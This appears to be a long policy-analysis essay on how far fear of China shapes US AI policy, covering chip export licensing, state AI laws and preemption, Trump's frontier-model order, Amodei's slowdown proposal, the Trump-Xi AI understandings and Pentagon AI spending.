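| H20 sales, July and August 2025 | Chipmakers could sell again but had to pay 15 percent | Rare earths, revenue, Huang's lobbying |
| H200 sales, December 2025 | Chipmakers could sell a better chip but had to pay 25 percent | Revenue, jobs, Huang's lobbying |
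| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chipmakers lost some sales to data centres abroad | Embarrassment over Megaspeed |

The Biden controls are the clearest example of the US government accepting economic losses to restrict China's access to chips. Trump's record is mixed, but he has consistently refused to license Blackwell chips for China, which is a costly restriction. Nvidia would gladly sell them, and if the government cared only about revenue, it could take 25 percent of a much larger sum. Fear of China may not be the only reason for the restriction, since it also benefits American companies that want more Blackwells, but a total ban would be hard to explain without that fear.

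Enforcement also matters, because a poorly enforced ban costs Nvidia less than it seems to. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July 2026 that BIS had not added any Chinese company to the Entity List since the previous October, a gap he said had not occurred in more than a decade. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had built their latest models with Blackwell chips. Meeks said Huang acknowledged in closed-door testimony on December 1 that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but maintained that the company had obeyed the law. An administration that was deeply afraid of Chinese AI would probably have enforced its export controls more strictly.

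Trump's decisions followed news about Chinese AI less closely. DeepSeek's R1 was a reason to tighten controls in early 2025, and the April ban on the H20 might have been a late response to it. Nothing in the next three months suggested that Chinese AI had become less dangerous, but by July Beijing had shown how much harm it could do by withholding rare earths, and Huang had been to see the president. The approval of the H200 in December did not follow any sign of Chinese weakness either.

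There is little evidence of what officials say in private. Axios reported that Bessent confronted Lutnick about Megaspeed in the White House Situation Room, away from television cameras. This makes it less likely that his public anger was only a performance, though someone evidently told reporters about the meeting.

Other interests could explain much of what Trump did. Meeks has pointed to Nvidia's reported $25 million gift towards a White House ballroom, which he says came months before the H200 approval, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. That timing does not show that the gift bought the approval. But Trump himself said the policy was good for jobs and taxpayers, which would have been reason enough to allow sales even if he had never thought about an AI race.

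### Do the sales refute the fear?

One reading of the sales is that the administration's fear of China is a pretence. It says it is in a race for global dominance, yet it has licensed the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to Chinese companies, including some that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. On this reading, officials act on fear of China only when doing so costs the AI industry nothing, and they find a reason to ignore it when Nvidia would lose sales.

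This goes too far, because the ban on Blackwells costs Nvidia a great deal. The record better fits a more modest claim, that fear of Chinese AI sets an upper limit on the chips Trump's officials will let China buy, while trade talks, revenue and lobbying decide how much they allow below it. In July 2025 Lutnick said China would get only the "fourth one down" in Nvidia's range. Five months later Trump approved the H200, which Reuters calls a second-tier chip, so commercial and diplomatic pressure seems to have raised the limit too.

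Nvidia and David Sacks reject the premise that selling chips to China means not caring about the race. They argue that a China that depends on American chips is easier to beat. Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch to Huawei's, and money spent on Nvidia chips cannot pay for Huawei's research. Huang repeated in his December testimony that shutting Nvidia out would give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve. The same argument could justify selling China any American chip that Huawei is close to matching.

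But Sacks and Huang do not seem to share a motive. Sacks calls himself a China hawk. Huang said weeks before he resigned that although Nvidia competed against China, the Chinese were "not our enemies", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*. He also said that America should serve the Chinese market "for as long as we can". So for Huang the race is at most a way to present a policy he wanted for other reasons. Nvidia's opposition to the clause that would have put American buyers first also fits commercial interest better than a wish to see America win.

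### Telling a strategy from a pretext

The strategy of keeping China dependent on American chips rests first on whether those chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power and Huawei can make only 30. If Nvidia sells them 50, China has 80 units instead of 30, and Huawei still sells everything it makes. Huawei would start losing sales only once Nvidia sold more than 70. These numbers are invented, but David Feith cites low estimates of Huawei's output, which suggest that manufacturing capacity limits the company's sales more than demand does. If so, selling H200s would mostly give China more computing power in the short run.

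Defenders can reply that the benefit comes later, when Huawei can make more chips but developers are too used to Nvidia's to switch. But the Chinese government can shorten that dependence. It stopped its companies from buying Nvidia chips in 2025 and has kept pushing for self-reliance since. A strategy of dependence can work only if Beijing doesn't notice it or if resisting would hurt China too much. Beijing has probably noticed, because Lutnick described the plan on television.

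When Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 in August 2025, Bessent said this showed that the Chinese were worried about Nvidia's chips becoming the standard there. Strong Chinese demand would presumably have shown that the strategy was working, so he could have counted either result as a success. Roy (2026) notes in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that by the day BIS issued the H200 rule, Sacks had already acknowledged that China was rejecting the chip and outsmarting the American strategy. The administration went ahead with the rule anyway. It may have hoped that Beijing would give in, but it may also have wanted the sales for reasons other than making China dependent.

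The cap on H200 shipments fits the strategy of taking customers from Huawei as badly as the revenue charge does, because a government pursuing that strategy would want Nvidia's chips to be plentiful in China. The cap can be defended because Sacks also wants America to keep far more computing power than China, but a smaller quota would preserve that lead better than the charge does.

Remote access is another test of the dependence argument. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia uses American technology just as much as one that buys them, and Washington can cut off its access more easily because the chips are outside China. Someone who wanted to keep China dependent should therefore prefer renting to exports. The administration did the opposite in November 2026 when it restricted renting and left the H200 rule in place. That fits a fear that Chinese companies were getting too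 much computing power, or a wish to respond to the Megaspeed scandal, better than a strategy of dependence.

Sacks's objection to congressional control raises the same doubt. He endorsed a post saying that Brian Mast's AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 2, would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China. A president needs freedom from congressional control more to bargain with chips over minerals and tariffs than to keep Chinese developers on American technology, since customers are more likely to depend on a supplier whose terms don't change with every summit.

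The government's files probably contain more direct evidence. If officials believed the dependence argument, then before approving the H200 they should have compared it with Huawei's best chips, estimated how many Huawei sales it would prevent, and decided what result would make them stop the sales. If the files contain only revenue forecasts and notes on the trade talks, the argument was probably a pretext. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and will then be able to subpoena those records.

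## China as the reason not to regulate or slow down

Fear of China and the interests of American business conflict over chip exports but usually align on safety rules, because an official could oppose a new rule either to beat China or to please AI companies. The most informative cases are therefore those in which the China argument failed, or in which people who used it accepted a similar delay for another reason.

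### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener about catastrophic risks from AI. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down. If they broke the rules and a model did great harm, the state's attorney general could have sued them.

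Opponents of the bill used China in two ways. Andreessen Horowitz claimed the bill would give China the lead. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that the federal government, rather than a state, should regulate frontier models because AI mattered so much to national security and American competitiveness. Other objections did not involve China. Some start-up founders threatened to leave California, and some academics feared that companies would stop publishing open-weight models if the state could hold them responsible for what other people did with the models.

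People who feared China were on both sides of the bill. Anthropic, whose head wants democracies to keep powerful AI from their rivals, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk also supported the bill, although he was building frontier models at xAI.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, and his veto message does not mention China. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a system was being used in a risky setting. He feared it would give the public a false sense of security. He noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which is a reason to worry about losing the industry, but to other states as much as to China. He also rejected the view that California has no role in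 regulating AI's implications for national security.

A veto message is a public justification, so Newsom may have had reasons he left out. He had met Xi in Beijing a year earlier to promote cooperation on climate, and warning about China might have been awkward for him. But exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener on frontier AI. DeepSeek had released R1 in the meantime, so if fear of a Chinese lead had decided the veto, he should have had even more reason to veto SB 53.

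The bills also differed. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. But it leaves out much of what companies had feared in SB 1047, and they fought it less. The contents of the bills and how hard the industry fought them therefore explain Newsom's two decisions better than events in China do.

### Overriding state laws

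The campaign to override state AI laws is a harder test of the China argument because its supporters needed Congress to act and have repeatedly failed to get it to do so.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill the ten-year moratorium that the House had passed that year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin overstates the opposition, because the moratorium had clearly lost by then and even Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it. The day before, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had abandoned a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years, because she worried about its effect on state laws that protect children online and stop companies from copying musicians' voices.

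Some of the moratorium's opponents were China hawks. Josh Hawley of Missouri had introduced a bill in January 2025 to cut American ties with Chinese AI, but he still wanted states to be free to regulate American companies. These positions are consistent, because a Missouri law against harmful chatbots helps a Beijing laboratory only if it slows American research. The moratorium's supporters had to show that state laws slow that research enough to matter, and Hawley was not convinced, despite his fear of China.

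That November, Trump wrote on social media that China would easily catch up unless the United States replaced the states' rules with one federal standard. He asked Congress to put the standard in the annual defence bill, the natural place for a measure meant to help the country beat a military rival. Republican leaders left it out, and Trump signed his executive order on state laws on December 11.

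The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" laws from receiving some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI rules. The privacy group EPIC denies that a president or an agency can cancel state laws this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress could settle the matter by statute.

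Colorado is the best candidate for a case in which federal pressure weakened a state AI law. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 law, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled. But Polis had asked the legislature to revise the 2024 law on the day he signed it, and the legislature had already delayed it once, so he may have wanted the change even without pressure from Washington. In the same month, Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law that the lobby group CCIA had asked him to veto.

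By the summer of 2026 the main bill in Congress was much more limited than the moratorium had been. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act followed in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as SB 1047, and would stop states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On November 19 Trahan proposed making the bill's requirements a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte has not agreed to her changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

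The election gave her more reason to do so. Democrats won both houses, and in one exit poll 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In 2026 the China argument did not overcome voters' worries about data centres near their homes.

CCIA can make its case without China. Its chief economist estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, though this depends on the group's own assumptions. At a conference on December 1, CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, complained that some states require websites to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they can use to do it, and that conflicting rules hurt small companies most. *Panelists Debate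 Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI". A company with customers in fifty states would want one set of rules even if China had no AI industry, so fear of China is not needed to explain what CCIA wants. The votes in Congress also suggest that fear of China was not enough to get state laws overridden.

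### The order Trump postponed

On May 21, 2026, Trump called off a ceremony to sign an executive order on frontier models, a few hours before he was due to sign it in front of the heads of several AI companies. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want to do anything that would get in the way of that lead. Binkley (2026), in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, reports that government and banks had been pressing for some check on such models because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

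Semafor reported that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had pushed for the delay, according to Reuters. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that would have had to decide whether to submit their models, and Sacks invests in technology through his firm, Craft Ventures. Their companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. If Semafor is right, the pressure came from people with a commercial interest in the outcome, though Sacks had also argued for light regulation while he was in government. Trump himself worried that the order could be a "blocker" when AI was bringing investment and jobs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026).

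Twelve days later Trump signed a different version of the order. The draft's terms come from press reports, mainly by the *New York Times*, and the signed order's terms come from Cameron (2026), *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*.

| | Draft in May | Order of June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Do companies have to take part? | No | No |
| Government access before release | Between 14 and 90 days | Up to 30 days |
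| Help for banks, hospitals and utilities | A voluntary partnership with AI developers, led by the Treasury | Early access for "trusted partners", and a clearinghouse where government and companies fix software flaws |

The longest review fell by two thirds, from 90 days to 30. A defender of the race argument could say that the cut was meant to protect the American lead. Epoch AI estimates that China lags by about four months, so a 90-day review could use up most of that lead, while a 30-day review would use up only about a quarter.

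While the government tests a new model before release, the company's researchers can still use it and train the next one. A longer wait might even help preserve the American lead, because Chinese companies can't distil a model until they have access to it. The delay mostly costs the company revenue, and it keeps American customers, including the armed forces, from using the model. The lost revenue could weaken the United States in the long run if it would have paid for research. A company would want to avoid these losses even if it had no Chinese competitor.

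Nothing in the public evidence suggests that China became less threatening between May 21 and June 2, and the danger from Mythos was the same. The known changes were to the text of the order, which gave the industry a shorter maximum review. If Trump sincerely feared that the draft would endanger the American lead, a modest concession to the companies was enough to reassure him. Participation was voluntary in both versions, so any company that thought the review harmful could have refused.

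*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that later in June the government stopped Anthropic from selling Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks, because officials feared that users could get around the models' protections against hacking. The ban was compulsory and hurt a leading American company, so it is better evidence of what officials would sacrifice than either version of the order. Congress had passed no law on AI safety, so officials had to use export control law. That law is about foreign access, so they may have been thinking partly of Chinese hackers. Even so, within weeks of Trump's remark about protecting America's lead, his administration had interrupted sales of two of the models responsible for it.

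### Amodei asks for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He had often warned about China, and he did not withdraw the warning. He writes that refusing to build AI could place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast is reckless (Amodei, 2026). He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, and he warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

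The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes Amodei's plan. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier laboratory. Laboratories in democratic countries would then agree to limit the pace of progress, with an antitrust exemption to make such agreements legal. Finally, the United States would seek agreements with China at four levels, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. The third level is a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve their successors, which Amodei models on SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles.

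Amodei also wants to hold China back while this happens, by blocking sales of advanced chips and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models. Falcucci's *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* quotes the essay as calling China a "grave danger" and a Chinese lead "militarily existential". So Amodei seems to fear a Chinese lead at least as much as the officials who turned him down, but he draws the opposite conclusion about speed. Much like Aschenbrenner, he reasons that a large lead is valuable because it gives the leader time to be careful.

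The argument has a weak point in the period before any deal with Beijing, when American laboratories would already be moving more slowly while China was free to carry on. Amodei told CBS News that this was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. Chip controls would have to slow China enough to make up for American restraint, and nobody can be sure that they would.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Amodei does not explain how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant. Trump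 says much less than Amodei about how a lead would turn into victory, so the same objection applies to him.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported the proposal within two days. Musk's support is surprising if he did help to stop the May order, though he may view limits that companies negotiate among themselves differently from a government review. Altman suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

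These endorsements were easy to make, and Amodei has an interest in the slowdown he proposes. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and doubts that the industry should police itself. A slowdown could help a leading company keep its lead. That explains Amodei's position better than it explains the support of his competitors, who would be agreeing to remain behind him.

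### The refusals

Trump refused within three days. He told reporters that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Bessent thought AI companies should answer for what they create, but he insisted that America stay ahead and said that if China led in AI "nothing else would matter". House Speaker Mike Johnson said on September 15 that a moratorium would cost America its competitive edge over China, according to Reuters reporting quoted by Qi.

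Johnson's objection is strongest against a moratorium that only Americans observe. Amodei had proposed a slower pace and eventual agreement with China, so the objection counts against the early stages of his plan but not the final one.

Trump also gave reasons that did not depend on China. He called the danger of AI "a hoax", said that robots were not going to take over the world, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would ruin them. Someone who believes this has no reason to slow down, even if China has no AI. So however sincerely Trump wanted to win, China was probably not a driver of his refusal by the strict definition.

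Sacks told the companies in his answer that he supported their "decision to be responsible" if unreleased models were scary enough to justify slowing down, but that they should stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. He accused them of seeking rules that would protect them from newer competitors, and of fearing lawsuits if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. Johnson also thought the companies could regulate themselves.

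Taken at face value, Sacks's reply shows that he was more worried about regulation than about lost time. He objected to the rules, but someone who believed that every month counted against China would object to the leading American laboratories slowing down even voluntarily. He may, however, have expected their competitors to make up for the slowdown, or he may have been daring the laboratories to do something he thought they wouldn't do.

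Those who opposed a slowdown also had less need to persuade people than those who wanted to override state laws, because doing nothing required no votes. Congress was divided and had no comprehensive AI bill close to passing. In late September, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one about electricity costs. Trump and Johnson therefore got the outcome they wanted whether or not their warnings about China persuaded anyone.

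### How the dispute looked in China

Beijing rejected the slowdown as well. On September 14 the Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned fear-mongering and confrontation over AI and called for open development. Experts quoted by Qi in *Global Times* claimed that both American camps wanted to contain China, Amodei by limiting everyone's progress and tightening chip controls, and Trump's officials by staying ahead. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, said Americans assume that other countries "will do to them what they would do to others".

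They are right that Amodei openly asks for controls on China as part of his plan, but they overlook how much the two camps' policies differed. Trump's officials had approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of H200 chips to Chinese companies, which Amodei opposed. A government that wanted to contain China above all else would have taken his advice on chips, even if it ignored his advice on the pace of AI development.

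The suspicion extended beyond state media. A professor at the University of Hong Kong called the essay "self-serving editorializing" by a company trying to hold on to a shrinking lead (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). Paul Triolo told Forlini that Xi did want a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, but that the two countries did not yet agree on how to test them, which ones to test, or what role government should play.

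Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, doubts that China would negotiate with people who describe it as Amodei does. He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. Amodei may have needed to describe China this way to be heard in Washington, where a proposal that sounds soft on China has little chance. If so, the same language would make it harder to get the Chinese government's agreement, which the last part of his plan requires.

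### What the summits agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. The best-documented results of the Beijing summit in May are the joint boards on tariffs and investment, not AI. By late September the two governments had held what *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls their first AI dialogue, while Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public. However, Biden's officials had already discussed AI risks with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024.

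At the Washington summit that week, Xi told Trump that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026). The White House then announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents, which some compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as saying there were no specific new developments on AI. Trump wanted to leave regulation "exactly where it is".

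Before the next meeting, Bessent said in a November 10 speech in New York that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be useful because each country could learn which dangers the other takes seriously without either revealing how its models work.

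In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but added that the technology had some bad elements and "we have to be careful".

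The next day Bessent announced the understanding on military AI. He told CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). Then Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology. In a report carried by the Arizona station KJZZ, NPR treated this as a significant change because Trump had insisted that regulation would help China.

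He had said something similar to Fox News after the summit. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that he claimed both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not regulations that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He based that limit on economic losses rather than on China.

| Announcement | Who made it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September | White House; China also spoke of continuing talks | What the two sides are trying to agree on |
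| Incident channel, September | Both governments | What counts as an incident, and what each side must tell the other |
| Human involvement in military action, November | Bessent | What counts as a major action, and how anyone would check |
| Joint guardrails, November | Trump | Content, timing and how they would apply |

The military understanding is vague on the most important point, which is how much a person must approve. An army can use AI to find a target in drone footage, recommend an attack on it, or carry out the attack. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether it would be enough for a person to approve an entire operation, or whether a commander would have to confirm every strike. If approving the operation were enough, a single approval could release a thousand autonomous drones.

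The Chinese government has not confirmed Bessent's version in detail. Xinhua, its news agency, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention limits on military systems. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding extends that agreement to a wider and less clearly defined set of actions.

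In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) reported on November 28 that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work. Lau and colleagues' survey of American technology policy, published on December 1, describes new plans in Congress for AI laws and chip limits but reports no text for the joint guardrails.

### Weak fear, fear of AI, or bargaining

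Trump's agreements on AI do not show that he was never much afraid of China. An incident channel and a promise to keep people involved in military decisions do not slow American laboratories, so even a president who was terrified of a Chinese lead, and who thought that whoever wins AI wins everything, could accept both. Bessent said as much, telling CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Joint guardrails might slow American companies down, but so far they have no content.

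Fear of AI may also have grown enough to compete with fear of China. Trump's remark that the technology may be "too super" fits this explanation, as do the June order and the ban on Anthropic's models, which both followed warnings about hacking. By November, technology outages in the United States had also become so troublesome that he replaced the White House's cyber director. If his fear of AI did grow, the change was recent and partial, because in the same week he called the technology "almost completely good".

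The election explains the timing at least as well. Trump's party had lost both houses of Congress on November 3, after a campaign in which AI mattered to many voters. Announcing guardrails lets him respond to those voters without accepting a law written by Democrats, and announcing them with Xi protects him from the charge that he is letting China win.

The third explanation is that Trump is bargaining, which is consistent with race models even when fear is strong. If his preferences are those of a stag hunt, he could mean everything he says about the danger of losing and still want an agreement that binds both countries, but it would not make sense for him to slow down alone. His record fits this explanation fairly well, though it fits a president who only wants a good headline just as well.

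The New Indian Express discusses a newer model by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI. The model has two players, and the outcome depends on the size of the lead, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is anything to win. Both sides may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear being cheated. In the fourth case, which the researchers call Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

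Johnson and Bessent seem to expect China to subvert a slowdown, and Amodei's answer is to take away the laggard's chips. In the model, however, the laggard stops subverting a slowdown when it comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, not when its chip supply falls. If that is right, telling Beijing about AI incidents would do more for a slowdown than chip controls, and the incident channel is more useful than it looks. The Party journal *Qiushi* warned about an intelligence explosion days before the Shenzhen summit, which is a small sign that some people in China already see the potential damage as high. There is no evidence that Trump or his advisers took the warning into account.

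Trump says that the winner of AI wins everything, and Bessent that nothing else would matter. If the stakes are that high, few agreements could be worth keeping. Any deal they offered Xi would be more credible if they described the stakes more modestly.

China would also need a reason to agree. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. This is a problem for Amodei, whose chip controls are meant to preserve the American lead while both countries slow down. He could plan to trade the controls away later, but then they would no longer guarantee the lead that makes slowing down feel safe.

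Verification is at least as hard. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963 because they could detect them from a distance. They left out underground tests, which they could not detect that way. Satellites could count the missiles that SALT limited. But a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

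The promise about military decisions has a similar weakness. Having a person approve an attack takes time, so an army that removes that person can act faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. Pete Hegseth wants speed for American forces too. In a crisis, each side would be tempted to let AI decide, and neither could see whether the other had done so.

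Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they agreed on a text that defined a major military action or listed the incidents each side must report, they would show that they want more than an announcement. How much Trump fears China would become clear only if he considered a limit that American companies disliked and that China had also agreed to accept. Because China would be bound by the same limit, he could no longer justify a refusal by saying that it would race ahead.

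## What the US government buys and funds

A government that feared losing an AI race to China would probably buy weapons and software suited to a war over Taiwan and get them to its forces quickly. It would keep its best AI suppliers even when they were difficult to work with. It would also continue to fund the research that a decades-long contest requires, and try to attract foreign scientists who might otherwise work for a rival.

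The size of a budget is weak evidence of fear, because a department gives up nothing by asking for more money. Officials' priorities within the budget and what they are willing to lose are better evidence.

### The Pentagon's AI budget

The Pentagon requested about $0.8 billion for AI in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024. For 2027 it requested $58.5 billion, according to the Department of War's *Overview* (2026) of that year's budget. This is more than thirty times the 2024 figure, but the two totals do not cover the same things. The 2027 total includes the networks that link sensors and commanders across the armed forces, and most of it would pay for data centres.

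| Main parts of the 2027 request | Billions of dollars | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| "AI Arsenal" | 46.0 | Government-owned supercomputers in secure data centres, with extra capacity from companies |
| Adding AI to existing systems | 6.8 | Military and business activities |
| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network | 2.3 | Helping commanders across the services make decisions together |
| AI research | 2.2 | Military and business purposes |

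Officials describe the AI Arsenal as a way "to win the AI arms race", but they do not name China in their account of the AI spending. The chapter on AI and drones in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) does not name China either. The slides for the official briefing, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), never mention China and call defending the homeland the department's primary mission.

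Officials may have avoided naming China for diplomatic reasons, even if China was their main worry. They prepared these documents in the weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, and in the overview they cite his goal of "a stable and fair relationship with China".

It is impossible to say how much of the budget is for a Pacific war. The overview's section on deterring China lists $11.7 billion for the Pacific Deterrence Initiative, which pays for bases, exercises and equipment in the region, and $2 billion to support Taiwan. Together these are less than 1 percent of the $1.45 trillion request. But the initiative excludes anything the department could easily move to another region, so a submarine or an AI data centre doesn't count even if planners expect to use it against China.

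Officials do not break down AI spending by region either, or separate combat uses from office work. Some of the money is clearly for administration. The department wants its whole workforce to use commercial chatbots through a platform called GenAI.mil, and it requested another $500 million for projects that include automating its own processes, intelligence reports and maintenance. A large organisation would want such tools in 2026 even if it had no enemies, so the growth in AI spending since 2024 is a poor measure of fear of China.

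Other conflicts also shaped the request. The Department of the Air Force (2026) told a House committee in April that its share would fix shortfalls revealed by EPIC FURY, a recent military operation, and that the homeland was its top priority. The Pentagon also wants $4.4 billion for Middle East operations in support of Israel, more than twice what it wants for Taiwan.

Outside the budget's section on deterring China, officials name the country most directly when they discuss minerals. They write that recent Chinese export restrictions exposed the danger of relying on "a single adversarial nation" for processed materials. They request $48.8 billion to find other sources, slightly more than they want for the AI Arsenal. Trump's remarks suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick was cautious over chips for fear of what Beijing might withhold, and the minerals request fits that explanation.

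None of the $46 billion requested for the AI Arsenal is in the ordinary defence budget, although that budget would grow by $242 billion under the 2027 request. The department put the AI Arsenal money in a separate request that depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bare majority of the Senate pass budget measures. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), updated in September, still listed the $350 billion of reconciliation money for defence as a request. If Republicans don't pass it before January, Democrats will decide whether it passes.

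If the administration thought the AI Arsenal was essential to beating China, it could have set aside part of the $242 billion for it. Officials can argue that reconciliation money lasts for several years and is more flexible, and that they also used it for missile defence, which Trump certainly wants. Still, relying on reconciliation for the AI money was a risk they did not take with most of their ships and aircraft.

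### Replicator

Replicator was a more direct response to China than anything in the AI budget. Kathleen Hicks, Biden's deputy defence secretary, announced it in August 2023. China has more ships and missiles in the western Pacific than the United States can quickly match, so the Pentagon planned to offset them with cheap autonomous drones that commanders could accept losing. The Pentagon aimed to field "multiple thousands" of them on land, at sea and in the air within 18 to 24 months, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

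By the deadline in August 2025, the forces had received hundreds of drones. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number is classified. Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more were on contract, and T.S. Allen, who had run the programme until a few months earlier, considered it a success, according to Maher's *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (2025). Other defenders said that Replicator's real achievement was changing how the Pentagon buys new technology, which may be true, but Hicks had promised to deliver drones by the deadline.

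The missed target is weak evidence about motive, because the Pentagon is often late with weapons it badly wants. The funding is better evidence. An opinion article in Defense One (2026) blamed the slow progress partly on the programme's lack of consistent money and a permanent home in the Pentagon. In late 2025 the Trump administration moved the whole programme to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. The group received $225.9 million for 2026, or about 2 cents of every $100 in the defence budget. This was a strange response to a shortfall of thousands of drones if officials thought they were needed to stop a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

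Then the administration requested $54.6 billion for the same group in 2027, more than 240 times as much. According to Breaking Defense (2026), only $1 billion of this is in the ordinary budget. The rest, like the AI Arsenal, depends on reconciliation.

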